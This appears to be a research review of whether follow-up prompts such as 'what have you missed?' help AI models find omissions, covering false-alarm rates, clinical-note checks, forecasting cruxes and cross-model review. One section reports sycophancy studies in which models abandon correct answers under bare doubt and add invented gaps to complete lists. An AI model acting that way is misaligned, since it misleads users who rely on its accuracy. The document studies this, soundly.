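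The 72B model restored far more of the missing words, but it also added five times as many words to complete keys. If it added about as many to incomplete keys, it proposed five or six words per key and restored, on average, three-quarters of a missing word. Someone checking its suggestions would have had to read about seven to find one word that the researchers had removed.

The reviewers also deleted too much. A complete key had between three and eight words, and the 7B model removed two of them on average. Its 71% success with wrong words therefore overstates its ability to detect them, since a reviewer that deletes a large part of every key will catch many planted errors by accident.

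### Correcting for false alarms

Chen and colleagues allow for this with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

hit rate − false-alarm rate

The hit rate is how often the reviewer catches a planted error. A reviewer that reports a gap in half of all answers without reading them has a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so it scores 0. A perfect reviewer scores 1.

They applied the correction to GPT-5.1 on synonyms and on their rule-based word lists. For the word lists, the reviewer saw all 15 candidate words and the key.

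| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists: wrong words | 0.943 | 0.640 | 0.303 | 0.215 to 0.395 |
| Word lists: missing words | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.092 | −0.013 to 0.197 |
| Synonyms: wrong words | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.204 | 0.133 to 0.273 |
| Synonyms: missing words | 0.569 | 0.842 | −0.273 | −0.337 to −0.208 |

GPT-5.1 restored 63.6% of the missing words on the word lists, but it also added something to 54.4% of the complete keys. The difference was 9.2 percentage points, and the interval included zero. For wrong words, the difference was well above zero on both tasks.

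The synonym result needs a caveat. Because WordNet is incomplete, some of the "false" additions to complete keys were probably genuine synonyms.

The correction is also harsher than it looks. The reviewer scored a hit only if it named the word that the researchers had removed, but adding any word to a complete key counted as a false alarm. The synonym score could therefore fall below zero even if GPT-5.1 did no worse than a reviewer that hadn't read the key. On the word lists, GPT-5.1 must have added something to at least 63.6% of the incomplete keys, and possibly to many more, so 0.092 probably understates its ability to detect a gap.

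The 54.4% is harder to dismiss, because even with 15 words and a simple rule in the prompt, GPT-5.1 still made an unnecessary addition to more than half of the complete keys. But Chen and colleagues generally ran their models without reasoning. Since reasoning made GPT-5.1's own word lists nearly perfect, it would probably prevent many of these false alarms too.

How much an alarm is worth also depends on how common gaps are. Suppose that 100 clinics have drafted plans and 40 of the plans have a gap. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50% reports a gap in 24 of the 40 incomplete plans and in 30 of the 60 complete ones:

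24 ÷ (24 + 30) = 44%

Only 24 of the 54 alarms are right. For a manager who knew only that 40% of such plans have gaps, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of a gap to 44%. Hearing that nothing was missing would lower it only to 35%, because 16 of the 46 plans that passed have a gap. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, there would be 27 alarms and 24 of them would be right. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the hit rate omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most here.

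Asking a model "What have you missed?" nearly always produces a list. If the rate is close to 100% for complete and incomplete plans alike, a manager who gets six more items can't tell from that alone whether the plan had a gap. The items themselves may be useful, but someone has to check them.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Missing words in a list are a narrow kind of omission. Fox and colleagues tested a case closer to ordinary use by removing facts from notes of medical consultations. They gave the reviewing model the consultation transcript and one note, which either lacked a fact, contained an added or altered fact, or was a complete control.

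Planting the omissions was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally.

They tried eight versions of the reviewer, which differed in what it had to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it. Each version's score was the percentage of flawed notes it rated below the complete note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% when facts had been added or altered, and between 50% and 63% when facts had been removed.

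In practice, a reviewer has only one note and must decide whether to flag it. The two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but both also flagged 32% of the complete notes. That difference of 8 to 10 percentage points was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once repeated runs on the same note were combined. When the removed fact was also stated separately elsewhere in the note, even the best version of the reviewer performed close to chance.

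A few of these false alarms may have been justified. Fox and colleagues checked each complete note against a list of facts from the transcript rather than the whole transcript, and 17 of the 98 notes they had repaired still failed their strictest check. But those 17 notes are too few to account for a false alarm rate of 32%.

The reviewer was a GPT model running without reasoning. Fox and colleagues also gave two of the eight versions to a Gemini model, whose reasoning can't be turned off entirely. With one version, Gemini flagged only about 20% of the notes with omissions, but it flagged just 1% to 4% of the complete notes, so a flag was some evidence of an omission. Removed facts were still much harder for it to detect than added or altered ones.

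People may not have the same weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted errors. This suggests that omissions aren't always harder to catch than errors. The task was different, though, so the figures don't show that physicians are better than models at finding omissions.

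Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. They had one model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another check whether each fact was in the note. This replaces the search for omissions with a series of checks for specific facts. The two-model method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. One model given the same procedure in a single prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

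That single prompt worked only when the model had room to reason. Without it, the same instructions flagged 23% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the complete ones. (The researchers also chose a new cut-off for raising an alarm, so reasoning may not deserve all the credit.)

The researchers built their test by listing facts from transcripts, which might unfairly favour a method that does the same. They answer that a cruder method with different prompts was about as good at ranking complete notes above incomplete ones. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the new method and the best earlier reviewer disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which, and sided with the new method every time. The physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample, but these checks make it unlikely that the new method's advantage comes entirely from how the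 test was built.

Still, the better of the two methods missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions, even with the transcript in the prompt. The clinic manager's model has no transcript, so any list it checked the plan against would come from the same training as the plan and could lack the same items.

### Why no reviewer can certify that a list is complete

Chen and colleagues also make an argument about the limits of review that applies to people as much as to models. Suppose the manager can phone a specialist who always knows whether a given item belongs in the plan. If the manager reads out every item, the specialist will reject all the wrong ones.

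Missing items are different, because the manager has to think of an item before asking about it. Suppose the manager asks about 50 more items and the specialist says the plan needs none of them. The plan could still lack a step the manager never mentioned, such as redirecting the line the hospital uses to fax test results. The specialist would give the same answers if the plan were complete, so the manager can't tell from them whether it is.

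A reviewer can't certify that a list is complete if there are more possible items outside the list than it can ask about, and it has neither a count of what the list should contain nor an outside guarantee that the list covers everything. Whatever the reviewer asks, at least one possible item goes unchecked, and the answers would be the same whether or not that item belonged on the list. This is true even if the reviewer judges individual items perfectly. It would not be true if the reviewer knew that a plan needed exactly 15 steps, for example, or had a list of every possible step.

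Someone who can't rule out an omission may still be able to notice one, as Chen and colleagues point out. The manager might well think of the fax line, and so might a model. A count can also show that something is missing, although the manager would still have to find out what. We also can't tell from the argument how likely a gap is. If the manager asked about 50 sensible items and the plan needed none of them, that would be good evidence that the plan was nearly complete, and most decisions don't require more certainty than that.

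The argument also can't explain GPT-5.1's results on the word lists. All 15 candidates were in the prompt, so 15 checks would have shown whether a key was complete. GPT-5.1 made mistakes because it failed to use information it had. Better models or more reasoning could remove such mistakes, but no improvement in models can remove the limit on open questions.

Repeated review can leave a list with fewer wrong items but more missing ones. A reviewer that only deletes what it can challenge will remove wrong items, and perhaps some right ones, but will never restore a missing one. Chen and colleagues report signs of this in an automated system that wrote school test questions, drafted answer keys and then reviewed its own drafts. Errors from wrong answers in the keys fell with each round of review, while errors from missing answers rose. Among the answer-key errors that a commercial AI grader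 diagnosed, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions.

The ratio is weak evidence. When the researchers reran the grader on answers it had failed, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time for questions of this type. The first drafts may also have had more omissions than wrong inclusions.

### Does the question invite an invented gap?

The question "What have you missed?" assumes that something is missing. A model might add filler to a complete answer because it can't recognise that the answer is complete, or because it can but goes along with the assumption. Telling the model that it can answer "nothing is missing" would fix only the second problem.

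The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, respond to doubt. Each model answered classification questions, such as multiple-choice science problems. The researchers then challenged each answer without giving any reason to think it was wrong. On average, models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

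Laban and colleagues used five challenges. The same correction applies to their results if we count changing a wrong answer as a hit and changing a right one as a false alarm.

| Challenge | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 30.6% | 21.4% | 9.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 36.4% | 24.8% | 11.6 |
| The person has a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 57.8% | 43.9% | 13.9 |
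| The person's teacher said the answer was wrong | 64.2% | 52.2% | 12.0 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 68.9% | 54.4% | 14.5 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" raised the rates at which the models changed right and wrong answers by about 30 points each, but the difference between the two rates grew by only three points. The models became much more willing to change their answers, but hardly better at choosing which ones to change. Since most of the first answers were right, accuracy fell by 22.9 points with the added sentence and by 8.1 without it. Even the small difference between the rates overstates how well the models corrected their mistakes, because a changed answer to a multiple-choice question can be wrong again.

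These models are long out of date, and the better ones already changed their answers less often. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. FlipFlop also tested replacing an answer rather than adding an item. Adding an item is an easier way to satisfy the person, so models could be more likely to invent one after a follow-up question.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content still lead models to abandon correct answers to factual questions, and that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrects wrong ones. For short factual answers, almost all of a person's influence comes from stating a specific alternative rather than from expressing disagreement. If this carries over to plans, a manager who asks whether a plan should include a specific unnecessary item is more likely to get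 a bad addition than one who expresses vague doubt. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model correct itself immediately, and found that models gave way more often to the more aggressive ones.

A model may change its answer even when its reasoning hasn't changed. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under repeated pushback. In models that were strong at reasoning, the most common failure was that the written reasoning reached the correct option throughout the conversation, but the final answer switched to a wrong one. A model asked what it has missed could similarly reason that the plan is complete and then list additions anyway, though this is a guess because the study didn't test lists.

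Allowing a reviewer to find nothing doesn't solve the problem by itself. Fox and colleagues' reviewer was free to pass a note. When it had to check only whether the transcript supported what the note contained, its false-alarm rate on complete notes was 8.9%. Also asking whether anything important was missing raised that rate to 31.8%, and raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%.

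Models also differ in how readily they reject a false assumption. BullshitBench measures whether a model objects to a question with a nonsensical premise. According to a summary of a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude models objected most clearly, while the GPT and Gemini models tested accepted the premise about half the time. Newer releases weren't reliably better. Asking what a plan has missed also involves a false premise if the plan is complete, but a much subtler one. Almost any plan could have a gap, so a model has less reason to object.

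False-alarm rates in recent tests range from 0.2% for the Quran recitations to 54.4% for GPT-5.1's word lists, and are higher still for synonyms. Models, prompts and reasoning varied between these tests, so the range has no single explanation. The lowest rate came from current models that had a fixed text to compare with and a definition of what counted as a mistake. A manager who asks a model "what have you missed?" about a plan gives it no such text or definition.

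## Do the added considerations matter to the decision?

A consideration can be true and missing from an answer without affecting anyone's decision. Comparing suggestions with a reference set doesn't always show which ones matter, since software teams wanted to keep some that weren't in their own backlogs. Forecasting allows a more direct test because a forecast ends in a probability. Researchers can measure whether adding a consideration changes that probability and whether the change brings it closer to what happened.

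### What a model's own forecasts disagree about

Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own cruxes, the sub-questions on which its repeated forecasts differ and which could change the result. They had models forecast 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. For each game or event, they ran many rollouts (full runs from prompt to probability).

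For the basketball games, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 nano three scouting reports on each team and asked it to predict the cruxes. To find the actual cruxes, the same model made nine forecasts of each game, each from a different pair of reports, then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the facts on which they disagreed. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one predicted crux was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?" and one actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

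The same crux can appear in many different wordings, so the researchers compared the predicted and actual lists as follows:

1. They drew 25 cruxes at random from each list and pooled them.
2. A separate model scored every pair on whether settling one crux would settle the other.
3. A clustering program grouped the cruxes that matched, without using any information about which list they came from.
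4. The researchers calculated the overlap, which is the share of clusters containing cruxes from both lists.

The overlap is hard to interpret by itself. A crux that matches nothing forms a cluster of one, which can't contain cruxes from both lists, so even two very similar lists could have a low overlap. To allow for this, the researchers kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" among the 50 cruxes, and measured the overlap again. After a shuffle, a cluster of two contains both labels 51% of the time, and a cluster of three 77% of the time. The baseline is the average overlap over 1,000 shuffles, which estimates the overlap we should expect if both lists were random samples from the same pool.

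They also had a model extract cruxes from a single finished rollout and compared those with the actual cruxes in the same way.

| | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball: predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball: read from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus: predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus: read from one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. This means that cruxes tended to match others of the same kind, whether predicted or actual. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by naming facts at random, because the shuffle only relabels existing cruxes.

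Vague predictions accounted for some of the difference. When the researchers asked for more specific ones, the gap for basketball narrowed from 24.7 percentage points to 16.4. The overlap stayed at about 17%, and the gap narrowed only because the baseline fell.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used a small model to predict the basketball cruxes. On Metaculus, the predicting model had only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers checked their matching method against another language model's judgments rather than people's.

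The most important limit is that every crux counts equally, so missing one that would barely move the forecast lowers the overlap as much as missing a decisive one. The number of turnovers, for example, is one statistic from one earlier game that anyone could look up, and it should hardly decide a forecast. Some disagreements may have arisen only because one scouting report mentioned a fact and another didn't.

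Naming cruxes beforehand also differs from reviewing an answer. A model that receives a follow-up question can read its finished answer, so the single-rollout condition is the closer comparison, and results there were much better. But even in that condition, the model was identifying cruxes already in the answer rather than looking for missing ones.

The study is better evidence that one answer reveals little. In basketball, the number of distinct actual cruxes rose from 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. The clinic manager could similarly compare plans from separate conversations to find decisions to think about, such as whether to run the old records system alongside the new one for a month or switch it off on launch day. However, plans don't end in a probability, and Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the cruxes of an open-ended request.

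### Value of information

One way to give important cruxes more weight is to measure each crux's value of information, the average reduction in uncertainty from learning its answer. Dai and colleagues measure uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has 1 bit of uncertainty when the probability of yes is 50%, 0.72 bits when it is 80% or 20%, and none when the answer is certain.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the new records system will launch on time. The vendor is equally likely to finish the laboratory connection by June or to miss that date. If it finishes, the chance of an on-time launch rises to 80%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 20%. The value of finding out is:

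1 − (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 0.28 bits

Learning whether the vendor will redesign its logo is worth 0 bits, because the chance of an on-time launch is 50% either way. If the vendor has a 2% chance of going bankrupt, learning whether it will is worth only about 0.02 bits, even though bankruptcy would make an on-time launch impossible. The answer will almost certainly be no, which would raise the chance of an on-time launch only to 51%.

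This measure leaves out the stakes. A 2% chance of bankruptcy could still be the manager's biggest worry, just as carbon monoxide matters even when it is unlikely. For a plan, a more useful test is to ask what the manager would do under each possible answer and how much harm the wrong choice would do. The advice to match diagnosis names passes this test, because the manager would pay for the matching if the two systems differed and skip it if they didn't.

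### CruxBench

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench from 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that should be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model then worked out the crux's answer and when it became known.

The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after. They scored the change in bits, so a move from 50% to 80% scores 0.28. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero. We can observe only one answer to each crux, so the method can't measure the value of a single crux. But if prices are sound probabilities and the crux caused the change, the average score over many cruxes is a fair estimate of their average value.

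| | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to 57% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | to 55% |
| Largest move, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

The random-timing baseline is what a crux would score if its answer arrived at a random hour in the period. Prices move all the time for other reasons, so the baseline is nearly half of Claude Opus 4.6's score. Only the three models in the table beat it by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers didn't correct for testing eight models. The hindsight figure isn't a realistic target, because the largest move may have come from news nobody could have expected.

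Across eight models, CruxBench scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, as measured by an index of performance on more than 50 other benchmarks. This suggests newer models would choose better cruxes, although the sample is small and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, still scored 0.009.

Small differences between cruxes had large effects on their scores. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. Most readers would probably find the two equally relevant, but the first scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002. The market moved when the police arrested two suspects and hardly moved when charges followed four days later, because traders learned little from the charges that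 they didn't already know. An addition that repeats part of the original answer is similar, in that it is relevant but provides little new information.

Good cruxes also helped other models forecast. When the researchers gave three smaller models the cruxes that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and the answers to them, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better). This gave the smaller models an unrealistic advantage, because the answers only became known after the forecast date.

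*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote several sub-questions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then used the results to forecast the main question. Its Brier score improved to 0.132, from 0.141 when it had only the original research. The sub-questions may have directed the research well, or any extra research might have helped as much. Either way, listing the sub-questions without investigating them would not have supplied that research.

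### Imagining how a forecast could be wrong

Some omissions clearly matter. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave it a 30% chance. Its explanation didn't mention that Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. A forecaster built by the researchers' company, FutureSearch, considered the summit and gave the bill a 70% chance. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened.

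When the Opus agent ran again, it found the summit in a broader search but still gave only 35%. We can't tell from one vote how much weight the summit deserved. But the second run shows that a model can find an important consideration and barely change its conclusion, so a follow-up question may recover an omission without improving the decision.

FutureSearch's forecaster was more accurate overall. To find out what it did differently, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each forecast's explanation and rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent each was in it. One habit was the pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and works out the most likely reasons. This is close to asking oneself "what have I missed?" The table shows how often the pre-mortem ranked in the top three, alongside each forecaster's Brier score on 1,367 questions.

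| | Pre-mortem in the top three | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's forecaster | 37.8% | 0.119 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 9.5% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 4.3% | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 6.8% | 0.152 |

Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, calls the correlation striking but says the company doesn't know whether the habit causes the accuracy. There are good reasons to doubt that it does. FutureSearch's forecaster had to include sections for the strongest arguments on each side in its explanations, while the other agents had no set format. A section for opposing arguments would make pre-mortems look prominent whether or not they affected the forecast. The Gemini agent also used pre-mortems less often than the GPT-5.4 agent and was more accurate.

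Other techniques could account for much of the difference. Liptay and colleagues list several that improve accuracy, including averaging repeated forecasts and correcting for past overconfidence. Averaging the forecasts of four agents lowered the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.125, nearly half of the total improvement to 0.119.

Another prompt told models to do a pre-mortem, along with about a dozen other pieces of advice, such as considering how often similar events have happened. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from research that someone else had gathered, this prompt improved its score from 0.141 to 0.129 (lower is better). When Claude Opus 4.6 did its own research, it scored 0.131 with or without the prompt. The pre-mortem may have contributed to Gemini's gain, but so may any of the other advice.

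FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's forecaster kept its lead against a newer model, beating Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 on a later set of questions. The company keeps the forecaster's design secret, so outsiders can't remove the pre-mortem and see whether accuracy falls.

### Trials of reflection prompts

A controlled trial can separate the effect of reflection from everything else a good forecaster does. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score; negative numbers mean better forecasts.

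| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Pre-mortem | −0.008 |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | −0.005 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning (start with a probability and update it) | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, the pre-mortem had a significant benefit, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they tested. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a prompt combining a pre-mortem with imagined scenarios changed the score by +0.004, which was also not significant.

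Pre-mortems may still help, despite these results. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for the pre-mortem's effect from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a benefit of 0.011, which was FutureSearch's advantage over Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch needed about 1,800 questions to measure its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 to within 0.003.

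The prompts also asked the models to reflect before forecasting, and the models couldn't look anything up. A pre-mortem might remind a model to check whether a summit is coming, but the reminder is of limited use if the model can't check.

Prompting newer models to consider more hasn't clearly made their predictions more accurate. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 predict the results of economic studies. One alternative prompt asked for a comparison with relevant literature, and another asked the model to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved accuracy across the models.

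*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) reports the trial closest to a follow-up question, because the model reflected after it had made a forecast. Llama 3.3 70B predicted whether deaths in an armed conflict would rise by more than 30% over the next two weeks. In some versions, it then reconsidered its forecast, either freely or by answering five questions that had it look for a counter-argument and a weakness, among other things. No version supplied new evidence. Deaths rose by more than 30% in 65 of the 310 cases. The table gives the F1 scores and the counts that the published scores imply.

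| | Rises predicted | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 115 | 25 | 0.278 |
| After free reflection | 157 | 33 | 0.297 |
| After five questions | 158 | 33 | 0.296 |
| After tailored instructions | 167 | 44 | 0.379 |
| Predicting a rise every time | 310 | 65 | 0.347 |

The five questions were no better than free reflection. Both led the model to predict about 40 more rises in deaths, of which only eight (19%) were correct. Choosing cases at random would have done roughly as well, since deaths rose in 21% of them. Reflection made the model predict more rises without making it better at identifying the cases where deaths rose, much as doubt made the models in the FlipFlop experiment change more of their answers.

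In the version with tailored instructions, the model first identified why it was uncertain, and the system then told it how to respond. For example, if the sources conflicted, it had to compare them one by one. This version did best, and the tailored instructions also helped GPT-4o. With Llama, however, the advantage over general reflection wasn't statistically significant, and the F1 score was only slightly higher than the score from predicting a rise every time.

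Llama's stated confidence was no more useful. After calibration, its Brier score was 0.166 with or without reflection, the same as for a constant forecast of 21%. The model had almost no skill at this task to begin with, so the trial is weak evidence about whether reflection helps with tasks that models do well, such as drafting a plan for a clinic.

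## Does the wording help, or only new information?

Tailored instructions may have helped Llama forecast conflict deaths, although they supplied no new evidence. Optimists would expect a better question to help in this way, while sceptics expect a gain only when something new enters the conversation. The clinic manager could follow up in several ways, which add different things:

| Follow-up | What it adds |
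|---|---|
| Ask "what have you missed?" | Only the hint that something is missing |
| Name a kind of gap, such as risks to patients | A standard for judging the plan |
| Ask a second model | Different training |
| Ask for a new plan in a new conversation | An attempt that the first plan can't influence |
| Supply a guide to moving patient records | Facts, and a list to compare the plan with |

### Asking again in the same conversation

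*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of review on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Each set of five included one piece of missing functionality, along with errors such as false facts and contradictions.

In one condition, after Claude had reviewed a piece, researchers told it that it might have missed something and asked it to check again, especially the parts it hadn't mentioned. The second review had an F1 score of 21.7%, the lowest of the ten conditions, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary self-review.

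That comparison is harsh because the prompt steered Claude away from errors it had already reported, so it's fairer to count the errors two reviews found between them. An ordinary self-review and a second pass found 53 of the 150 errors (35%), while two reviews in separate new conversations found 64 (43%). Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), also found that a new conversation worked better than repeated review in the old one, and attributed this to the conversation history, which the model can still see as it reviews. But a single review scored only 1.5 points higher in a new conversation than in the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The history seems to have mattered mainly when Claude reviewed its work a second time.

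### Naming the kind of gap

A question can name the kind of thing that might be missing without naming the thing itself. Dewri tested this in *GIER* with short descriptions of faults, such as leaving out context or exceptions needed for a full answer. The model scores its answer from 0 to 10 against each description, explains the scores and revises the answer. It repeats this five times.

Dewri used three tasks, with 100 examples of each. In the first, the model decided whether a scientific abstract supported a claim and quoted the evidence. In the second, it decided whether a privacy policy answered a question and selected the relevant sentences. In the third, it judged whether one statement followed from another and explained why. The table gives GPT-4.1's results.

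| | No descriptions | Descriptions in the first prompt | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims: correct verdicts | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Scientific claims: evidence found | 63% | 74% | 85% |
| Privacy policies: correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| Privacy policies: recall of sentences | 44% | 45% | 66% |
| Privacy policies: precision of sentences | 68% | 68% | 53% |
| Inference: correct verdicts | 57% | 57% | 55% |
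| Inference: people's reasons matched | 62% | 75% | 71% |

The supporting material became more complete, but the verdicts didn't become more accurate. For GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, revision also made the supporting material more complete on every task, but it made the verdicts more accurate in only two of nine cases. For scientific claims, half of GPT-4.1's gain came from putting the descriptions in the first prompt. The clinic manager could do the same by mentioning patient safety in the original request.

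In the privacy task, revising made the answers more complete but also led GPT-4.1 to answer more questions it should have left unanswered. Half of the questions had no answer in the policy, so the correct response was to select nothing, just as a reviewer should add nothing to a complete control. GPT-4.1 answered 21 of these 50 questions at first and 33 after revising. One question was whether "anything not mentioned" was installed on the user's phone, which no policy could answer. Dewri judged 11 of the 33 answers clearly poor or irrelevant. Many of the others were on a related topic or relied on a broad reading.

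To test whether the wording mattered, Dewri removed the prompt's description of incomplete coverage but kept the same number of revisions. The published changes imply that without it, GPT-4.1 found about 65% of the scientific evidence instead of 85%, and about 34% of the relevant privacy sentences instead of 66%. So revision alone didn't produce the gains, and what the prompt told the model to look for made a large difference.

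However, the remaining descriptions discouraged additions. The only description left in the privacy task warned against straying from the question's theme, so it's unsurprising that the model selected fewer sentences. The experiment had no version that simply asked what was missing, and a plain request for more might have produced some of the same gain.

### Is a description of a gap outside information?

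Dewri writes that the method introduces no new external information. The descriptions were the same for every example in a task, so, unlike RefineBench's feedback on failed items, they couldn't reveal which sentence a particular answer lacked.

But the descriptions did specify what a good answer should contain. Dewri wrote them by hand and refined them after trying them on 25 examples of each task. The description for scientific claims calls for every independent line of reasoning in the abstract, and the score is based on how many independent sets of evidence the answer quotes. The description therefore showed roughly how the answer would be graded. RefineBench's checklist gave Gemini 2.5 Pro more precise information of the same kind.

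A description like this gives the model outside information about the standard, though not about the answer, so sceptics can fairly count it as help. But it takes little effort to provide, because one description works for many answers and the person who writes it needn't know what is missing. The clinic manager could ask, "What could harm a patient during this move?" without having thought of allergies. That seems a better question than "What have you missed?", but Dewri's tasks all came with a text to search and the manager has only the plan, so Dewri's results may not apply.

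### Asking a second model

Song also had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the pieces Claude wrote. The table gives the share of planted errors each pair of reviews found.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice in the original conversation | 35% |
| Claude in two new conversations | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52% |
| Claude in a new conversation, plus GPT-5.4 | 57% |

Replacing one of Claude's two reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points. But the mixed pair found only about four points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and that difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so the manager might gain as much by using it for everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only another 1.3% of the errors.

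The sizes of these differences are uncertain. The figures come from the first of three runs. Claude found 56 errors in a new conversation in that run, but 37 and 29 in the other two. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song also excluded one run of Claude's reviews because most of its text appeared in the script that created the files. Song couldn't check the remaining Claude reviews against the model's original output.

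The second model helped least with omissions, the subject of this report. GPT-5.4 caught 21% of the cases of missing functionality and Claude caught 19%, even though only GPT-5.4 had the original request to compare the work with. The difference was much larger for false facts (58% against 48%) and contradictions (53% against 37%).

An example from *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into test environments for AI agents, fits this pattern. The model that had created five tasks and a second model both audited them with the same checklist. Both found the one clear omission, which was that three of the tasks relied on data that no step had loaded. The second model also found a wrong file location, two incompatible software versions and a download from an unofficial source, but none of these was an omission. This is a single case, and a second audit by the first model might have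 found the same extra problems.

A second model also makes its own mistakes. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models produced some findings that matched no planted error, and about 9% of these seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. Most of that 9% were claims that a feature or tool associated with Claude didn't exist. A second model could similarly flag a real feature of the clinic manager's new records system as nonexistent.

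### How alike models' answers are

Asking another model may add little if it tends to leave out the same things. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched about 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so the models best able to give a second opinion may also be among the least independent.

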